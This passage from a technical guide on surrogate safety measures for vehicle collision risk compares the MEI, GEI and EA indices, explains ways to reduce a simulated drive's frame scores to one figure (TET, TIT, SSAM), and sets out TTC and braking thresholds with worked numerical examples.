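EI and MEI use the same InDepth but different times. MEI uses the time until the bodies first touch (TTC2D), for which Cheng and colleagues adopt the method in Jiao's *A fast calculation of two-dimensional Time-to-Collision* (2023). At the crossroads, A's front reaches B's left side after 1.685 seconds, so

MEI = InDepth / (time to first contact) = 3.04 / 1.685 = 1.80 m/s

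AutoChengh calls EI's time "Time-to-Depth-Maximum", the time until the overlap would be deepest, and the MEI paper describes it as an estimate from the vehicles' centres. Both descriptions fit the time until the centres are closest to each other:

time to closest centres = −(x·v_x + y·v_y) / (relative speed)²

At the crossroads this is 380/200 = 1.9 seconds, which gives an EI of 1.60 m/s. (The sample output on AutoChengh's page shows 1.2 seconds, 0.3 metres and an EI of 1.5 m/s. It can only be an illustration of the file format, because 0.3 divided by 1.2 is 0.25.)

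The table compares the two indices on this crossing, on a variant with B 13.85 metres from the crossing point, and on the car-following pairs from the previous section, with each vehicle now 4.5 metres long.

| Situation | InDepth | Time to closest centres | EI | Time to first contact | MEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing, B at 18 m | 3.04 m | 1.90 s | 1.60 m/s | 1.685 s | 1.80 m/s |
| Crossing, B at 13.85 m | 0.11 m | 1.69 s | 0.06 m/s | 1.685 s | 0.06 m/s |
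| Town, closing at 10 m/s over 20 m | 1.80 m | 2.45 s | 0.73 m/s | 2.00 s | 0.90 m/s |
| Motorway, closing at 20 m/s over 40 m | 1.80 m | 2.23 s | 0.81 m/s | 2.00 s | 0.90 m/s |

When one car follows another, their centres would coincide only after the bumpers had touched, 0.45 seconds later for the town pair. At the moment of impact, EI therefore still divides by 0.45 seconds and gives only 4 m/s, whereas MEI is infinite. EI ranks the motorway pair above the town pair only because a faster car covers its own length in less time. With shorter vehicles, the gap between the two pairs' EI scores would shrink, although the braking needed would be the same.

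EI's later time is easier to defend at the crossroads. For B to pass in front, A's front left corner has to clear B's rear left corner, and on their present courses the two corners draw level only after 1.9 seconds. The cars must begin to separate before then, but MEI is slightly too strict in requiring them to complete the whole 3.04 metres by the first contact at 1.685 seconds.

With B moved forward to 13.85 metres, A's front still first touches B's side after 1.685 seconds, but it hits only the last 15 centimetres. If B arrived 0.015 seconds earlier, the cars would miss each other. TTC2D is the same for both crossings, but MEI falls from 1.80 to 0.06 m/s.

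The low score is correct if the positions are accurate. Suppose that B is really 14.85 metres from the crossing point, one metre farther back than the position the program used. InDepth is then 0.81 metres and MEI is 0.48 m/s, nearly eight times as high. A simulator has every exact position, but a real car's sensors only estimate them, so a program that calculates scores from those estimates can miss this kind of danger.

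The safety margin also complicates MEI. If B is 13.5 metres from the crossing point, the cars miss by 0.14 metres. A half-metre margin makes InDepth positive again, at 0.36 metres, but MEI is zero because the bodies never touch and TTC2D is therefore infinite. EI is still 0.21 m/s, because two approaching cars always have a finite time until their centres are closest. When MEI is used with a margin, TTC2D should therefore be calculated for the enlarged bodies, as InDepth is.

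### Why two following pairs get the same score

MEI is 0.9 m/s for both following pairs, although the motorway car needs to brake at 5 m/s² and the town car at only 2.5 m/s². The scores match because InDepth, like the required lateral acceleration, here measures how far the follower would have to move sideways to avoid a collision. The follower is moving straight at the vehicle ahead, so the sideways distance between their centres is zero. Each half-width is 0.9 metres, which makes InDepth 1.8 metres for both pairs.

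The queuing car from the first section also gets an MEI of 0.9 m/s, although it could avoid the collision by braking at only 0.5 m/s². So MEI can understate or overstate the danger for a following car, depending on whether steering or braking is the realistic way to avoid the collision.

MEI also does not check for free space beside the leader. If a lorry travels right beside the motorway car at the same speed, MEI for the car and the lorry is zero because they are not getting closer. MEI for the car and the leader is still 0.9 m/s, even though the sidestep would make the car hit the lorry.

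Cheng and colleagues designed MEI for lateral conflicts, in which the paths cross or merge, and tested it only on those. They suggest future tests on highways. The problem is smaller at a crossroads, because a driver can usually reduce InDepth by braking, without leaving the lane. For a following car, it makes sense to report DRAC alongside MEI, and to rely on DRAC when the neighbouring lanes are full.

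### GEI and its four assumptions about motion

EI and MEI both use the constant-velocity assumption, which fails on bends. A car that takes a curve with a 50-metre radius at 10 metres per second turns about 11 degrees every second. After two seconds, the straight-line prediction puts it 3.9 metres outside its true path, more than the width of a typical lane.

AutoChengh's *GEI*, a software toolkit, was written with motorcycles, scooters and mopeds in mind. Their riders filter between lanes, weave and cut in, so their paths often curve. Each road user needs one more input, its yaw rate, which is the speed at which its heading turns. The program then predicts the encounter four times:

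| Prediction | Road user A | Road user B |
|---|---|---|
| CV-CV | Straight on | Straight on |
| CV-CTRV | Straight on | Along its present curve |
| CTRV-CV | Along its present curve | Straight on |
| CTRV-CTRV | Along its present curve | Along its present curve |

CV stands for constant velocity and CTRV for constant turn rate and velocity. Each prediction has its own InDepth, time to first overlap and index, and the CV-CV index is MEI. By default, the program predicts 10 seconds ahead in steps of 0.05 seconds. It combines the four indices into a single GEI, but AutoChengh's description does not give the formula.

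The mixed predictions matter when one road user is about to stop turning. A scooter rider who swings out from behind a bus may straighten up in the next lane or carry on across it. A car in that lane might be on a collision course under one assumption and safe under the other. GEI does not base the score on only one of them, but it also doesn't use information, such as lane markings or where the rider is looking, that would indicate which is more likely.

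The yaw rate is also the least reliable input. Many trajectory datasets leave it out, and AutoChengh recommends estimating it from successive headings, with some smoothing. If tracking noise makes two headings recorded 0.1 seconds apart differ by one degree, the estimated yaw rate is 0.17 radians per second, nearly as high as that of the car on the 50-metre bend.

AutoChengh also publishes a worked frame with an expected result, which others can use to check their own programs. The frame contains two vehicles the size of articulated lorries, 17.0 and 16.3 metres long, travelling almost side by side at 22.9 and 25.0 metres per second. Their headings differ by less than four degrees. The expected InDepth is 8.16 metres and the time 2.28 seconds, so GEI is 3.58 m/s. Both yaw rates are zero, so all four predictions are identical, and the formulas for MEI above reproduce the result. Because the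 predictions are identical, the frame can't be used to check how a program combines predictions that differ.

### The smallest acceleration that avoids the collision

InDepth fixes the direction of the evasive movement in advance, at right angles to the relative motion. Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration*, remove that restriction. Their measure, EA, considers every direction and keeps the one that takes the least effort. It is the solution of an optimisation problem:

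EA = smallest |a| for which r(s) + ½·a·s² stays outside C, for every s from 0 to T

Here r(s) is the relative position s seconds from now if nobody reacts, and C is the set of relative positions in which the two bodies overlap. The vector a is a constant relative acceleration, which produces the displacement ½·a·s². T is how far ahead the program predicts motion, which was 7 seconds when Cheng and colleagues timed their code. If the present motion leads to no collision, EA is zero because no acceleration is needed.

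Under the constant-velocity assumption, the problem has an exact solution. The program splits the relative acceleration into a braking part against the relative motion and a sideways part across it. It represents the region to avoid as a set of barriers, each at a distance d_R ahead and extending a distance d_T to the side. With relative speed v, braking alone stops the relative motion before a barrier if

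braking = v² / (2·d_R)

which is the DRAC formula. Some sideways acceleration can replace part of the braking, but only if it moves the body past the end of the barrier in time. Below d_T·v² / (2·d_R²) it makes no difference. From there on, the braking still required is

braking = v · √(2·sideways / d_T) − (d_R / d_T) · sideways

For the car in town, v is 10 metres per second, d_R is 20 metres and d_T is 1.8 metres. The table lists some combinations that just avoid the collision.

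| Sideways acceleration | Braking still required | Combined acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 m/s² | 2.50 m/s² |
| 0.40 m/s² | 2.22 m/s² | 2.26 m/s² |
| 0.60 m/s² | 1.50 m/s² | 1.61 m/s² |
| 0.80 m/s² | 0.54 m/s² | 0.96 m/s² |
| 0.87 m/s² | 0.17 m/s² | 0.89 m/s² |
| 0.90 m/s² | 0 | 0.90 m/s² |

The smallest combined acceleration is 0.89 m/s², a swerve with slight braking. The same calculation for the motorway car gives 0.90 m/s², almost all of it sideways. Like MEI, EA does not separate the two pairs, because swerving requires the least acceleration in both cases and neither measure accounts for whether the next lane is free.

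EA separates the queuing car from the other two, whereas MEI gives all three 0.9 m/s. The queuing car is so close to the bumper ahead, and closing so slowly, that braking at 0.5 m/s² takes less effort than any swerve, so its EA is 0.5 m/s².

When the bodies meet at an angle, one barrier isn't enough to describe the region to avoid. The program samples points along the region's edge, turns each into a barrier and discards any redundant ones. The acceleration must satisfy all the remaining barriers. Cheng and colleagues show that the best acceleration must be on a short list of candidates, which the program can calculate and compare directly. It does this once for each side of the obstacle and keeps the lower result. Their code is public, but they are applying for a Chinese patent on this solution method.

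At the crossroads with B at 18 metres, EA is 1.64 m/s². A could brake at 1.39 m/s² while B accelerates at 0.87 m/s², for example. EA is a property of the pair and doesn't specify how much each vehicle must contribute. If B keeps its speed and A stays in its lane, A has to brake at 1.92 m/s². A developer therefore can't use EA directly as a measure of what the ego vehicle must do on its own.

For curved paths, there is no exact solution. The program tries many directions of acceleration, finds the smallest acceleration that avoids the collision in each, and searches more finely around the best direction. It shifts the predicted path of one road user but leaves its predicted orientation unchanged, so the body slides sideways without turning. If no acceleration below a preset limit avoids the collision, EA has no value under that limit.

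Cheng and colleagues use the same four combinations of straight and curved paths as GEI and take the plain average of the four EA values, to avoid the bias of assuming either path type. For example, extending a turning car's path in a straight line makes its normal cornering look like extra effort. But the average can be hard to interpret. If only one of the four predictions ends in a collision, and avoiding it takes 4 m/s², the reported EA is 1 m/s², which is too little to prevent that collision and more than the other three predictions require.

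Cheng and colleagues report that averaging four predictions takes about 5 milliseconds per frame in Python, so processing a ten-second run recorded at ten frames per second takes about half a second for each pair of road users.

### Metres per second and metres per second squared

TTC2D is in seconds, EI, MEI and GEI are in metres per second, and EA is in metres per second squared. EI, MEI and GEI measure the average rate at which the road users must remove the overlap, not the speed of either car.

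An average rate does not determine the acceleration. If two cars start with no movement across their relative motion and have to gain the whole InDepth by the time they would touch, the acceleration required is

2 × InDepth / (time to first contact)² = 2 × MEI / (time to first contact)

An encounter with an InDepth of 3.6 metres and 4 seconds left has an MEI of 0.9 m/s, as does one with 0.9 metres and 1 second left. The first requires an acceleration of 0.45 m/s² and the second 1.8 m/s², four times as much. They are equally dangerous by MEI, although reacting late has much worse consequences in the second.

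The units also affect how quickly each score rises if nobody reacts. The next table shows the crossing with B at 18 metres and again one second later.

| Measure | At first | One second later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC2D | 1.685 s | 0.685 s | Falls by 59% |
| EI | 1.60 m/s | 3.38 m/s | × 2.1 |
| MEI | 1.80 m/s | 4.44 m/s | × 2.5 |
| EA | 1.64 m/s² | 6.7 m/s² | × 4.1 |

InDepth is 3.04 metres in both frames, so MEI rises in inverse proportion to the time left. EA rises faster because the displacement from a constant acceleration grows with the square of time, so a driver with half the time needs about four times the acceleration.

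EA and TTC2D also differ when a driver does react. Cheng and colleagues describe a merging conflict in which one car slowed to give way. EA peaked at 1.21 m/s² and began to fall once that car was braking at 1.42 m/s². TTC2D kept shrinking as the cars drew closer and reached its lowest value, 1.64 seconds, when EA was only 0.07 m/s². A moment later, the cars were no longer on a collision course and TTC2D jumped to infinity. An analyst who looked only at TTC2D would place the most dangerous moment just before the conflict ended.

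The frame with the two lorries shows what can happen when a measure accounts for only one direction. Their relative speed is only 2.6 m/s, but it is diagonal to their length, so each lorry's half-width perpendicular to the relative motion is about 6 metres. This makes InDepth 8.16 metres and raises GEI above the 3.21 m/s of the dangerous left turn in the previous section. But the lorries can avoid a collision by cancelling their relative speed before they touch, which takes a relative acceleration of 0.57 m/s² and doesn't require them to move 8 metres. EA can't exceed that acceleration, because cancelling the relative motion is one of the options it compares. For long vehicles drifting together, an index based on InDepth can greatly overstate the effort needed to avoid a collision.

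An acceleration can also be roughly compared with tyre grip, unlike a rate in metres per second. The comparison must allow for EA being a relative acceleration, to which both cars can contribute. On dry asphalt, where each car can manage about 8 m/s², one car alone can't achieve an EA of 10 m/s², but two may if both react in the right directions. On packed snow, where each can manage about 3 m/s², even both together can't achieve it. None of the four measures takes the road surface as an input, so the score at the crossroads is 1.64 m/s² even on ice.

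Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that EA treats acceleration in every direction the same. A car can brake hard in a straight line but can't slide sideways at will, and a pedestrian can step back more easily than a lorry can swerve. Their formula also has no term for lanes, kerbs or traffic rules. They propose adding such differences for particular applications, but the analyst would then have to choose the weights. EA currently has no weights to tune, so two teams that use the same code and settings will get the same score from the same frame.

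Like DRAC, all four measures assume that the evasive movement can start at once. For the two cars at the crossroads, a one-second reaction time raises the evasive acceleration needed from 1.64 to 6.7 m/s². The measures also score only one pair of road users at a time. In a queue of three cars, the middle driver may brake to avoid the car in front and be hit from behind, even though both pairs had moderate scores a second earlier. Tailgating at equal speed scores zero on all four measures and on DRAC.

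## Scoring a simulated drive from its recorded trajectories

EI, MEI, GEI and EA each score a pair of road users at one instant. A one-minute simulated drive recorded ten times a second has 600 frames, so with 20 other road users around the ego vehicle, each index produces 12,000 scores. Reducing these to one figure requires several choices, so two teams using the same index can get different results from the same drive.

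The procedure is:

1. Record the position, speed, heading, yaw rate, length and width of every road user in every frame.
2. In each frame, pick the pairs of road users worth checking.
3. Extend the motion of both road users up to a chosen horizon.
4. Test whether their rectangles overlap, and note the first time they do.
5. Calculate the pair's score for that frame.
6. Reduce the frame scores to one number for the encounter or the whole drive.

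### Recording the drive

Data from real traffic need checking before scoring. Laughter compared the accelerations in the Nanjing expressway data with those implied by the changes in speed. The root-mean-square difference was 0.134 m/s², more than a quarter of the median acceleration.

With simulated data, mistakes are more likely to come from mismatched conventions. AutoChengh's EI code needs each vehicle's centre position and its heading in radians. If a simulator records the middle of the front bumper instead of the centre, each 4.5-metre car appears 2.25 metres too far forward. For the two cars at the crossroads, with B at 18 metres, this reduces the calculated time to first contact from 1.69 to 1.46 seconds.

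The EI and GEI programs also use a vehicle's heading as its direction of travel, which is wrong for a car skidding sideways. Jiao's code takes the two as separate inputs. The GEI code requires speeds of zero or more, so a reversing car has to be entered with its heading turned by 180 degrees.

The interval between frames limits how precisely a log records the most dangerous moment. AutoChengh's example data for EI have 100 frames per second, but ten per second is common. If the crossroads cars get within 0.5 seconds of contact before one of them reacts, MEI peaks at 6.1 m/s. A log with ten frames per second may have its last frame before that peak up to 0.1 seconds earlier, when MEI was 5.1 m/s. With 100 frames per second, the recorded peak would be at least 5.96 m/s.

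### Choosing the pairs

Fifty road users form 1,225 pairs, of which 49 include the ego vehicle. AutoChengh reports that calculating GEI for one pair in one frame takes 4.27 milliseconds on average. At that rate, a ten-second run at ten frames per second would take about 21 seconds to score for the ego vehicle's pairs and almost nine minutes for all pairs.

The EI program shortens the list of pairs by searching only within 100 metres. The GEI program has no such step. Each row of its input file already contains two road users, so the analyst has to choose the pairs beforehand.

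Scoring only the pairs that include the ego vehicle can miss danger it causes for others. If the ego vehicle cuts in front of a van and the van brakes, the car behind the van may come closest to crashing, but the van and that car would not be scored as a pair.

### Extending the motion and testing for overlap

AutoChengh suggests changing GEI's default horizon of 10 seconds and time step of 0.05 seconds, for example to 8 seconds and 0.1 seconds, to see how much the results depend on them.

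We can do the overlap test by hand for the two cars at the crossroads. After 1.6 seconds, car A extends from 6.25 to 1.75 metres west of the crossing point, and car B extends 0.9 metres on either side of it. The east-west gap between them is 0.85 metres, so they can't be touching. After 1.7 seconds, A's front is 0.75 metres west of the crossing point, so the east-west ranges overlap, and the north-south ranges do too. Cars at right angles need checking only in these two directions, so the first contact comes between 1.6 and 1.7 seconds.

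A program that tests for overlap at fixed time steps can miss a light scrape if the steps are too long. With B at 13.85 metres, the predicted overlap lasts only 0.015 seconds, so a program that tests every 0.05 seconds will usually miss it. If the frames are 0.1 seconds apart, each new frame tests the same future instants again, so a program that misses the overlap once will miss it every time. An exact calculation avoids this when the paths are straight. The GEI program must use something more precise than fixed steps, because the expected time in AutoChengh's worked frame, 2.2775 seconds, isn't a multiple of 0.05.

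The assumed path can affect the score more than the time step does. Lin and Althoff (2023), in *CommonRoad-CriMe*, an open-source toolbox for criticality measures, compared a TTC based on the vehicles' present motion along the lane with one based on a given prediction of their paths. In an urban scene, the first TTC was infinite because the other vehicle wasn't in the ego vehicle's lane. When the prediction included everything the other vehicle might do, a collision was possible after 2.25 seconds.

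The results were reversed in a rural scene, where the lane-based TTC was 3.7 seconds and the TTC along the planned and most likely paths was infinite. Those paths covered only 2 seconds, so they couldn't have revealed a collision at 3.7 seconds. An infinite score means only that the program found no collision within its time horizon, so a report should give the horizon with the score.

### Infinite scores and several road users

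Most frames contain no imminent collision. Lin and Althoff calculated time-to-collision (TTC) for 21,713 scenes from recorded and handcrafted scenarios, and it was above 10 seconds in about 20,000 of them. TTC is infinite when no collision is predicted, so a single such frame makes the average for a drive infinite, though it doesn't affect the minimum.

One solution is to cap the values. *SocNavBench* (2021), a simulated test for robots that move among pedestrians, limits TTC to 10 seconds because longer times are unlikely to affect what the robot does. The cap then largely determines the average. If TTC is 2 seconds in 10 of 100 frames and infinite in the rest, the average is 9.2 seconds with a cap of 10 and 4.7 with a cap of 5. DRAC, MEI and the inverse of TTC need no cap because they are zero when no collision is predicted.

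Jiao's code normally gives a negative score to frames in which the vehicles already overlap, but when the overlap is slight it can return a very small positive TTC or a very large DRAC. Jiao therefore recommends using a separate distance check to find and exclude overlapping pairs. In a simulated test, these overlaps should still count as collisions unless they come from a fault in the log.

Placeholder values can cause a similar problem. The GEI program has a faster mode that calculates only the GEI results and fills the columns for TTC, DRAC and other measures with default values, which readers could mistake for results.

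When several road users are nearby, Lin and Althoff take the worst score in each frame, which is the lowest TTC or the highest required braking. This gives the ego vehicle one series of scores, but it doesn't show how many road users were in danger. If the vehicles ahead and behind are both critical for the same 2 seconds, the combined series has 2 seconds of critical time, while adding the critical time of each pair gives 4 seconds.

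Checking only the vehicle ahead can miss conflicts with the vehicle behind. *Method for Comparison of Surrogate Safety Measures in Multi-Vehicle Scenarios* examined 199 lane changes on a Californian motorway in which a car moved between two others. In 156 of them, the car changing lanes was on a collision course only with the vehicle behind it, and in 32 only with the one ahead. A program that ignored the vehicle behind would have given those 156 lane changes a DRAC of zero.

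### Reducing a drive to one number

The simplest way to summarize a drive is by its worst frame, which shows how close the drive came to a collision but not how long it stayed close. *Extended Time-to-Collision Measures for Road Traffic Safety Assessment* (Minderhoud and Bovy, 2001) introduced two alternatives, intended for comparing traffic with and without a change such as a driver-support system.

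Time exposed TTC (TET) is the total time during which TTC is at or below a threshold:

TET = (number of frames at or below the threshold) × (time between frames)

Time integrated TTC (TIT) also counts how far below the threshold it falls:

TIT = sum of (threshold − TTC) over those frames × (time between frames)

TET is in seconds and TIT in seconds squared. On a graph of TTC against time, TIT is the area between the threshold and the part of the curve below it. The sum for TIT must leave out frames where TTC is above the threshold, or safe driving would cancel out dangerous driving.

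Take two drives, each recorded every half second. In one, another car cuts in sharply and the ego vehicle brakes hard. In the other, the ego vehicle closes on a slower lorry and brakes gently. The TTCs, in seconds, are:

| Time | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| Lorry | ∞ | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.6 | ∞ |

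Which drive was more dangerous depends on the summary:

| Summary | Cut-in | Lorry | Rated more dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest TTC | 1.0 s | 2.0 s | Cut-in |
| TET, threshold 3 s | 1.5 s | 4.0 s | Lorry |
| TIT, threshold 3 s | 2.25 s² | 2.8 s² | Lorry |
| TIT, threshold 2.5 s | 1.5 s² | 0.9 s² | Cut-in |
| 20th percentile (second-lowest frame) | 1.5 s | 2.0 s | Cut-in |
| Median | ∞ | 2.4 s | Lorry |

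Westhofen and colleagues consider TIT more accurate than TET, which counts a TTC of 2.9 seconds the same as one of 0.1. But TIT treats depth and duration as interchangeable, so a drive that stays one second below the threshold for two seconds scores the same as one that stays two seconds below it for one second, although the latter may leave no time to react. Moving the threshold from 3 to 2.5 seconds reverses TIT's ranking of the two drives.

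Percentiles are useful for real recordings, where a tracking error can produce an absurd value in a single frame. They are harder to justify for simulated data, because the worst value is usually not an error. Percentiles also depend on how much uneventful driving the recording contains. If both drives continue for another ten seconds without any danger, the 20th percentile becomes infinite for the cut-in and 2.4 seconds for the lorry, so the ranking reverses.

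The extra ten seconds do not change the lowest TTC, TET or TIT. Westhofen and colleagues point out that dividing TET by the scenario's length makes drives of different lengths comparable. The resulting share of time below the threshold suits ordinary driving, but a long, quiet approach can dilute one bad encounter. They also note that TET and TIT can be adapted to any measure that has a target value. With MEI, an analyst would count the time above a limit instead of below it.

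TIT can also be summed over every vehicle in a simulated road network. *A microsimulation approach for the impact assessment* (2020) does this for a system that warns drivers of a hazard ahead, with a threshold of 1.5 seconds. This total grows with the number of vehicles, so runs with and without the system must have the same traffic to be comparable. At 1.5 seconds, the lorry drive would add nothing to the total and the cut-in would add 0.25 s².

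Another option is to count encounters. *Evaluating Generative Vehicle Trajectory Models for Traffic Intersection Dynamics* (2025) counts encounters for which SUMO reports a TTC below 4 seconds, and the same two vehicles can appear more than once. The analyst needs a rule for when an encounter ends. If TTC goes from 3.9 to 4.1 and back to 3.9 seconds, ending the encounter whenever TTC rises above 4 seconds gives a count of two, though a human observer would see one.

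For drives that end in a collision, the lowest TTC is always zero, so it can't distinguish one drive from another. *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles* instead compares scores at 2, 1.38 and 1 seconds before impact. The 1.38-second value is a median driver response time in daylight, so about half of drivers couldn't respond in time if a measure detected the danger any later.

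The worst frame's score is a sensible main result for a safety test, because a long spell of mild danger shouldn't offset one very close call. TET is a useful addition. The stored result should also include the time of the worst frame and the other road user involved, so that someone can replay the encounter.

### SSAM, the American conflict counter

The US Federal Highway Administration automated much of this procedure nearly two decades ago with its Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM). Engineers use SSAM's lists of simulated conflicts to compare road designs, such as a junction with and without a separate left-turn lane. The agency's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation* (2008) describes four steps.

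SSAM first covers the area with a grid of squares about 15 metres wide. It then calculates where each vehicle would be in 1.5 seconds (the default TTC limit) at its current speed. It records the vehicle's rectangle in every square it would occupy, and tests for overlap only between vehicles that share a square. Finally, it moves each overlapping pair back in steps of a tenth of a second until they no longer overlap, which gives the TTC. A pair that still overlaps at zero seconds has crashed.

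SSAM keeps tracking each pair of vehicles after their collision course ends, in case the second vehicle soon enters a place the first has left. It records the lowest TTC and PET for the whole conflict, along with the speeds, the second vehicle's braking and an estimate of how much an impact would change each vehicle's velocity. If the simulator doesn't supply lane information, SSAM classifies each conflict by its angle, as rear-end below 30 degrees, crossing above 85 degrees and a lane change in between.

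SSAM's most unusual choice is to project a vehicle's motion along the path it actually took later in the simulation, rather than straight ahead or along its present curve. This works well on bends, where a car following its lane isn't mistaken for one about to leave it. But if a vehicle swerved to avoid a collision, the recorded path already includes the swerve, so the conflict may not appear in the results. Braking doesn't hide conflicts this way, because SSAM uses the speed at the present frame. The method is therefore a poor choice for evaluating driving software that often steers to avoid collisions.

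Testing a single moment 1.5 seconds ahead can also miss conflicts that arise suddenly. Two cars crossing at 10 metres per second would overlap for at most 0.63 seconds. If one of them changes course and puts them 0.8 seconds from contact, their predicted positions will no longer overlap at 1.5 seconds. The procedure described in 2008 would not detect this conflict unless SSAM had already listed the pair.

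According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model Overview*, version 3.0 of the model came out in 2017 and can distinguish vehicles on a bridge from those on the road below. The agency still describes the model as mainly for conventional cars, although the trajectory files may also contain pedestrians and bicycles.

### Replayed and reactive traffic

A simulator can rerun the same situation with different driving software, which is impossible on a road. The result depends on how the other road users behave. In replayed traffic, they follow recorded trajectories whatever the ego vehicle does. In reactive traffic, each follows a driving model and responds to the vehicles around it.

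Replayed vehicles preserve real human behaviour, but they respond to the original driver rather than the driving software. Suppose that in the recording a car follows 15 metres behind the original driver, both travelling at 12 m/s. If the software takes the original driver's place and brakes gently, at 2 m/s², where the original driver didn't, the replayed car hits it after 3.9 seconds. The scores worsen steadily until the collision, although almost any real driver following the software would have slowed down.

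Replay can also make the scores understate danger. If a recorded driver slowed to let someone merge, the replayed car slows at the same moment, even if the ego vehicle merges so abruptly that a real driver would have had no warning. The scores are most reliable while the ego vehicle stays close to the original driver's trajectory, so an analyst can stop scoring once the ego vehicle moves too far from that trajectory.

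Reactive traffic solves this problem, but many car-following models are designed to avoid collisions. Laughter's simulation test of CCAR, which had two vehicles in one lane, shows how much this can matter. The follower used the intelligent driver model, a standard formula that sets a vehicle's acceleration from its speed, the gap ahead and the closing speed. At a chosen instant, Laughter copied the simulated world and made the leader brake in the copy, to compare CCAR's prediction with what the follower did.

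In a pilot with the model's default settings, the vehicles never touched, because the follower kept very large gaps. Laughter then varied the settings from timid to aggressive drivers and ran 700 scenarios with 4,200 braking branches, of which 30.2% ended in contact. The follower used the same formula in both cases, and a developer who had kept the default settings might have concluded that sudden braking by the ego vehicle was harmless.

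The branches also test CCAR. When the leader braked at 6 m/s² with a gap of 12 to 20 metres, the share of branches that ended in contact rose from 22% to 60% as the follower's initial acceleration increased. This supports the idea that a follower accelerating towards its leader is in more danger than TTC indicates. The smallest gap that CCAR predicted had a moderate rank correlation (0.59) with the smallest gap in the simulation.

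CCAR predicted contact in only 16.5% of branches, compared with 30.2% in the simulation. Laughter attributes the difference to the follower braking more gently than the 6 m/s² that CCAR assumes. The 30.2% isn't an estimate for real traffic, because Laughter didn't match the mix of drivers to the Nanjing recordings.

### Simulated conflicts compared with real ones

A more direct check is to film a junction, simulate the same junction and compare the conflicts. Researchers did this with SSAM at one signalised intersection and found that the simulated conflicts, including those between merging or diverging vehicles, resembled the filmed ones in many ways. But the simulation overestimated the collision risk, especially for pedestrians, so a simulator can produce too many conflicts as well as too few.

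Different simulators also disagree with each other. The Federal Highway Administration modelled the same intersections in four traffic simulators and analysed all the trajectories with SSAM. The totals for two of the intersections at the morning and evening peaks were:

| Simulator | Intersection 1, morning | Intersection 1, evening | Intersection 2, morning | Intersection 2, evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
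| VISSIM | 85 | 47 | 181 | 214 |
| AIMSUN | 271 | 156 | 997 | 619 |
| Paramics | 427 | 118 | 565 | 485 |
| TEXAS | 2,178 | 878 | 2,242 | 4,652 |

For the first intersection in the morning, the highest conflict total among the four simulators is almost 26 times the lowest. Comparing designs depends less on these totals than on whether the simulators agree about which situation is worse. All four produce more conflicts in the morning at the first intersection, but at the second, VISSIM and TEXAS produce more in the evening, while AIMSUN and Paramics produce more in the morning.

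These are old versions of the simulators, and they model ordinary traffic, not driving software. But the same program did all the scoring, so the disagreement must come from the simulated traffic. A developer comparing two versions of driving software should run both in the same simulator with the same settings, repeat the runs with different random seeds, and check whether the ranking stays the same when the driver model changes.

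## Setting thresholds and rating a test scenario

Rating a drive requires a threshold beyond which its worst score counts as critical, or failed. Most studies set the threshold at a fixed number of seconds. Others flag scores that fall among the rarest few per cent in recorded traffic. Either way, the rating reflects both the scenario and the driver, while a developer usually wants to assess only one of them.

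### Fixed cut-offs

The American conflict counter described in the previous section records a conflict when TTC is 1.5 seconds or less. Cheng and colleagues suggest 3 seconds for a critical conflict. *Risk assessment and mitigation of e-scooter crashes with naturalistic driving data* (2022) divides encounters between cars and e-scooters into high, medium and low risk at TTCs of 1 and 2.5 seconds. *Dynamic Risk Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) sets thresholds at 1 and 2 seconds for the same kind of encounter. *AgentDrive* (Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah, 2026), a set of 300,000 driving scenarios written by language models, labels a run unsafe if TTC drops below 0.5 seconds or if the ego vehicle crashes or runs a red light.

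A run with a lowest TTC of 1.2 seconds would therefore get these labels:

| Scheme | Lines | Label at 1.2 s |
|---|---|---|
| American conflict counter | 1.5 s | Conflict |
| Cheng and colleagues | 3 s | Critical conflict |
| *Risk assessment and mitigation of e-scooter crashes with naturalistic driving data* | 1 s and 2.5 s | Medium risk |
| *Dynamic Risk Generation for Autonomous Driving* | 1 s and 2 s | "Attention", which counts towards the safety index |
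| Ferrag and colleagues | 0.5 s | Not unsafe |

The labels can mislead as much as the numbers. Ferrag and colleagues define a near-miss threshold of 1 second, but their labelling rule doesn't use it. Both of their labels for safe runs require the ego vehicle to have stopped at a red light, so a run without a traffic light can only be labelled "unsafe" or "inefficient".

Studies also apply the same threshold to different quantities. *Dynamic Risk Generation for Autonomous Driving* divides the distance to the e-scooter by the car's own speed, on the grounds that the car is much faster. The result is a time headway, the quantity that the "two-second rule" behind its 2-second threshold was made for. In the 2022 e-scooter data, cars averaged 12 mph and e-scooters 8.5 mph. If a car follows 8 metres behind an e-scooter at those speeds, the simplified formula gives 1.5 seconds, while the usual TTC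 is 5.1 seconds.

Even with one definition, no single TTC threshold suits every speed. A driver can avoid the collision by braking only if the time to brake is at least as long as the reaction time. With a one-second reaction time and braking at 8 m/s², the minimum TTC is 1.1 seconds for the queuing car from the first section, 1.6 for the town car and 2.25 for the motorway car. On packed snow, where braking is limited to 3 m/s², the motorway car needs 4.3 seconds. A 2-second threshold would flag the queuing car too early and the motorway car too late.

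A fixed threshold for required braking automatically adjusts for speed. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-type roads, defines an imminent collision risk as one that braking at less than 5 m/s² can't avoid. If the vehicle ahead holds a steady speed, this threshold corresponds to a TTC of 1 second at a closing speed of 10 m/s, 2 seconds at 20 m/s and 3 seconds at 30 m/s. The motorway car's DRAC is exactly at the threshold of 5 m/s², and the town car's is well below it.

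### Percentiles of recorded traffic

For a newer measure such as MEI, nobody has a feel for what counts as a high value. Cheng and colleagues therefore ranked the 1,548 urban encounters described earlier, which come from the Argoverse 2 driving dataset, by the worst value each one reached:

| Rank by each measure | Highest MEI | Lowest ACT | PET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 2.13 m/s | 0.77 s | 1.40 s |
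| Top 5% | 1.52 m/s | 1.43 s | 2.00 s |
| Top 10% | 1.22 m/s | 1.85 s | 2.20 s |
| Top 25% | 0.81 m/s | 2.52 s | 2.80 s |
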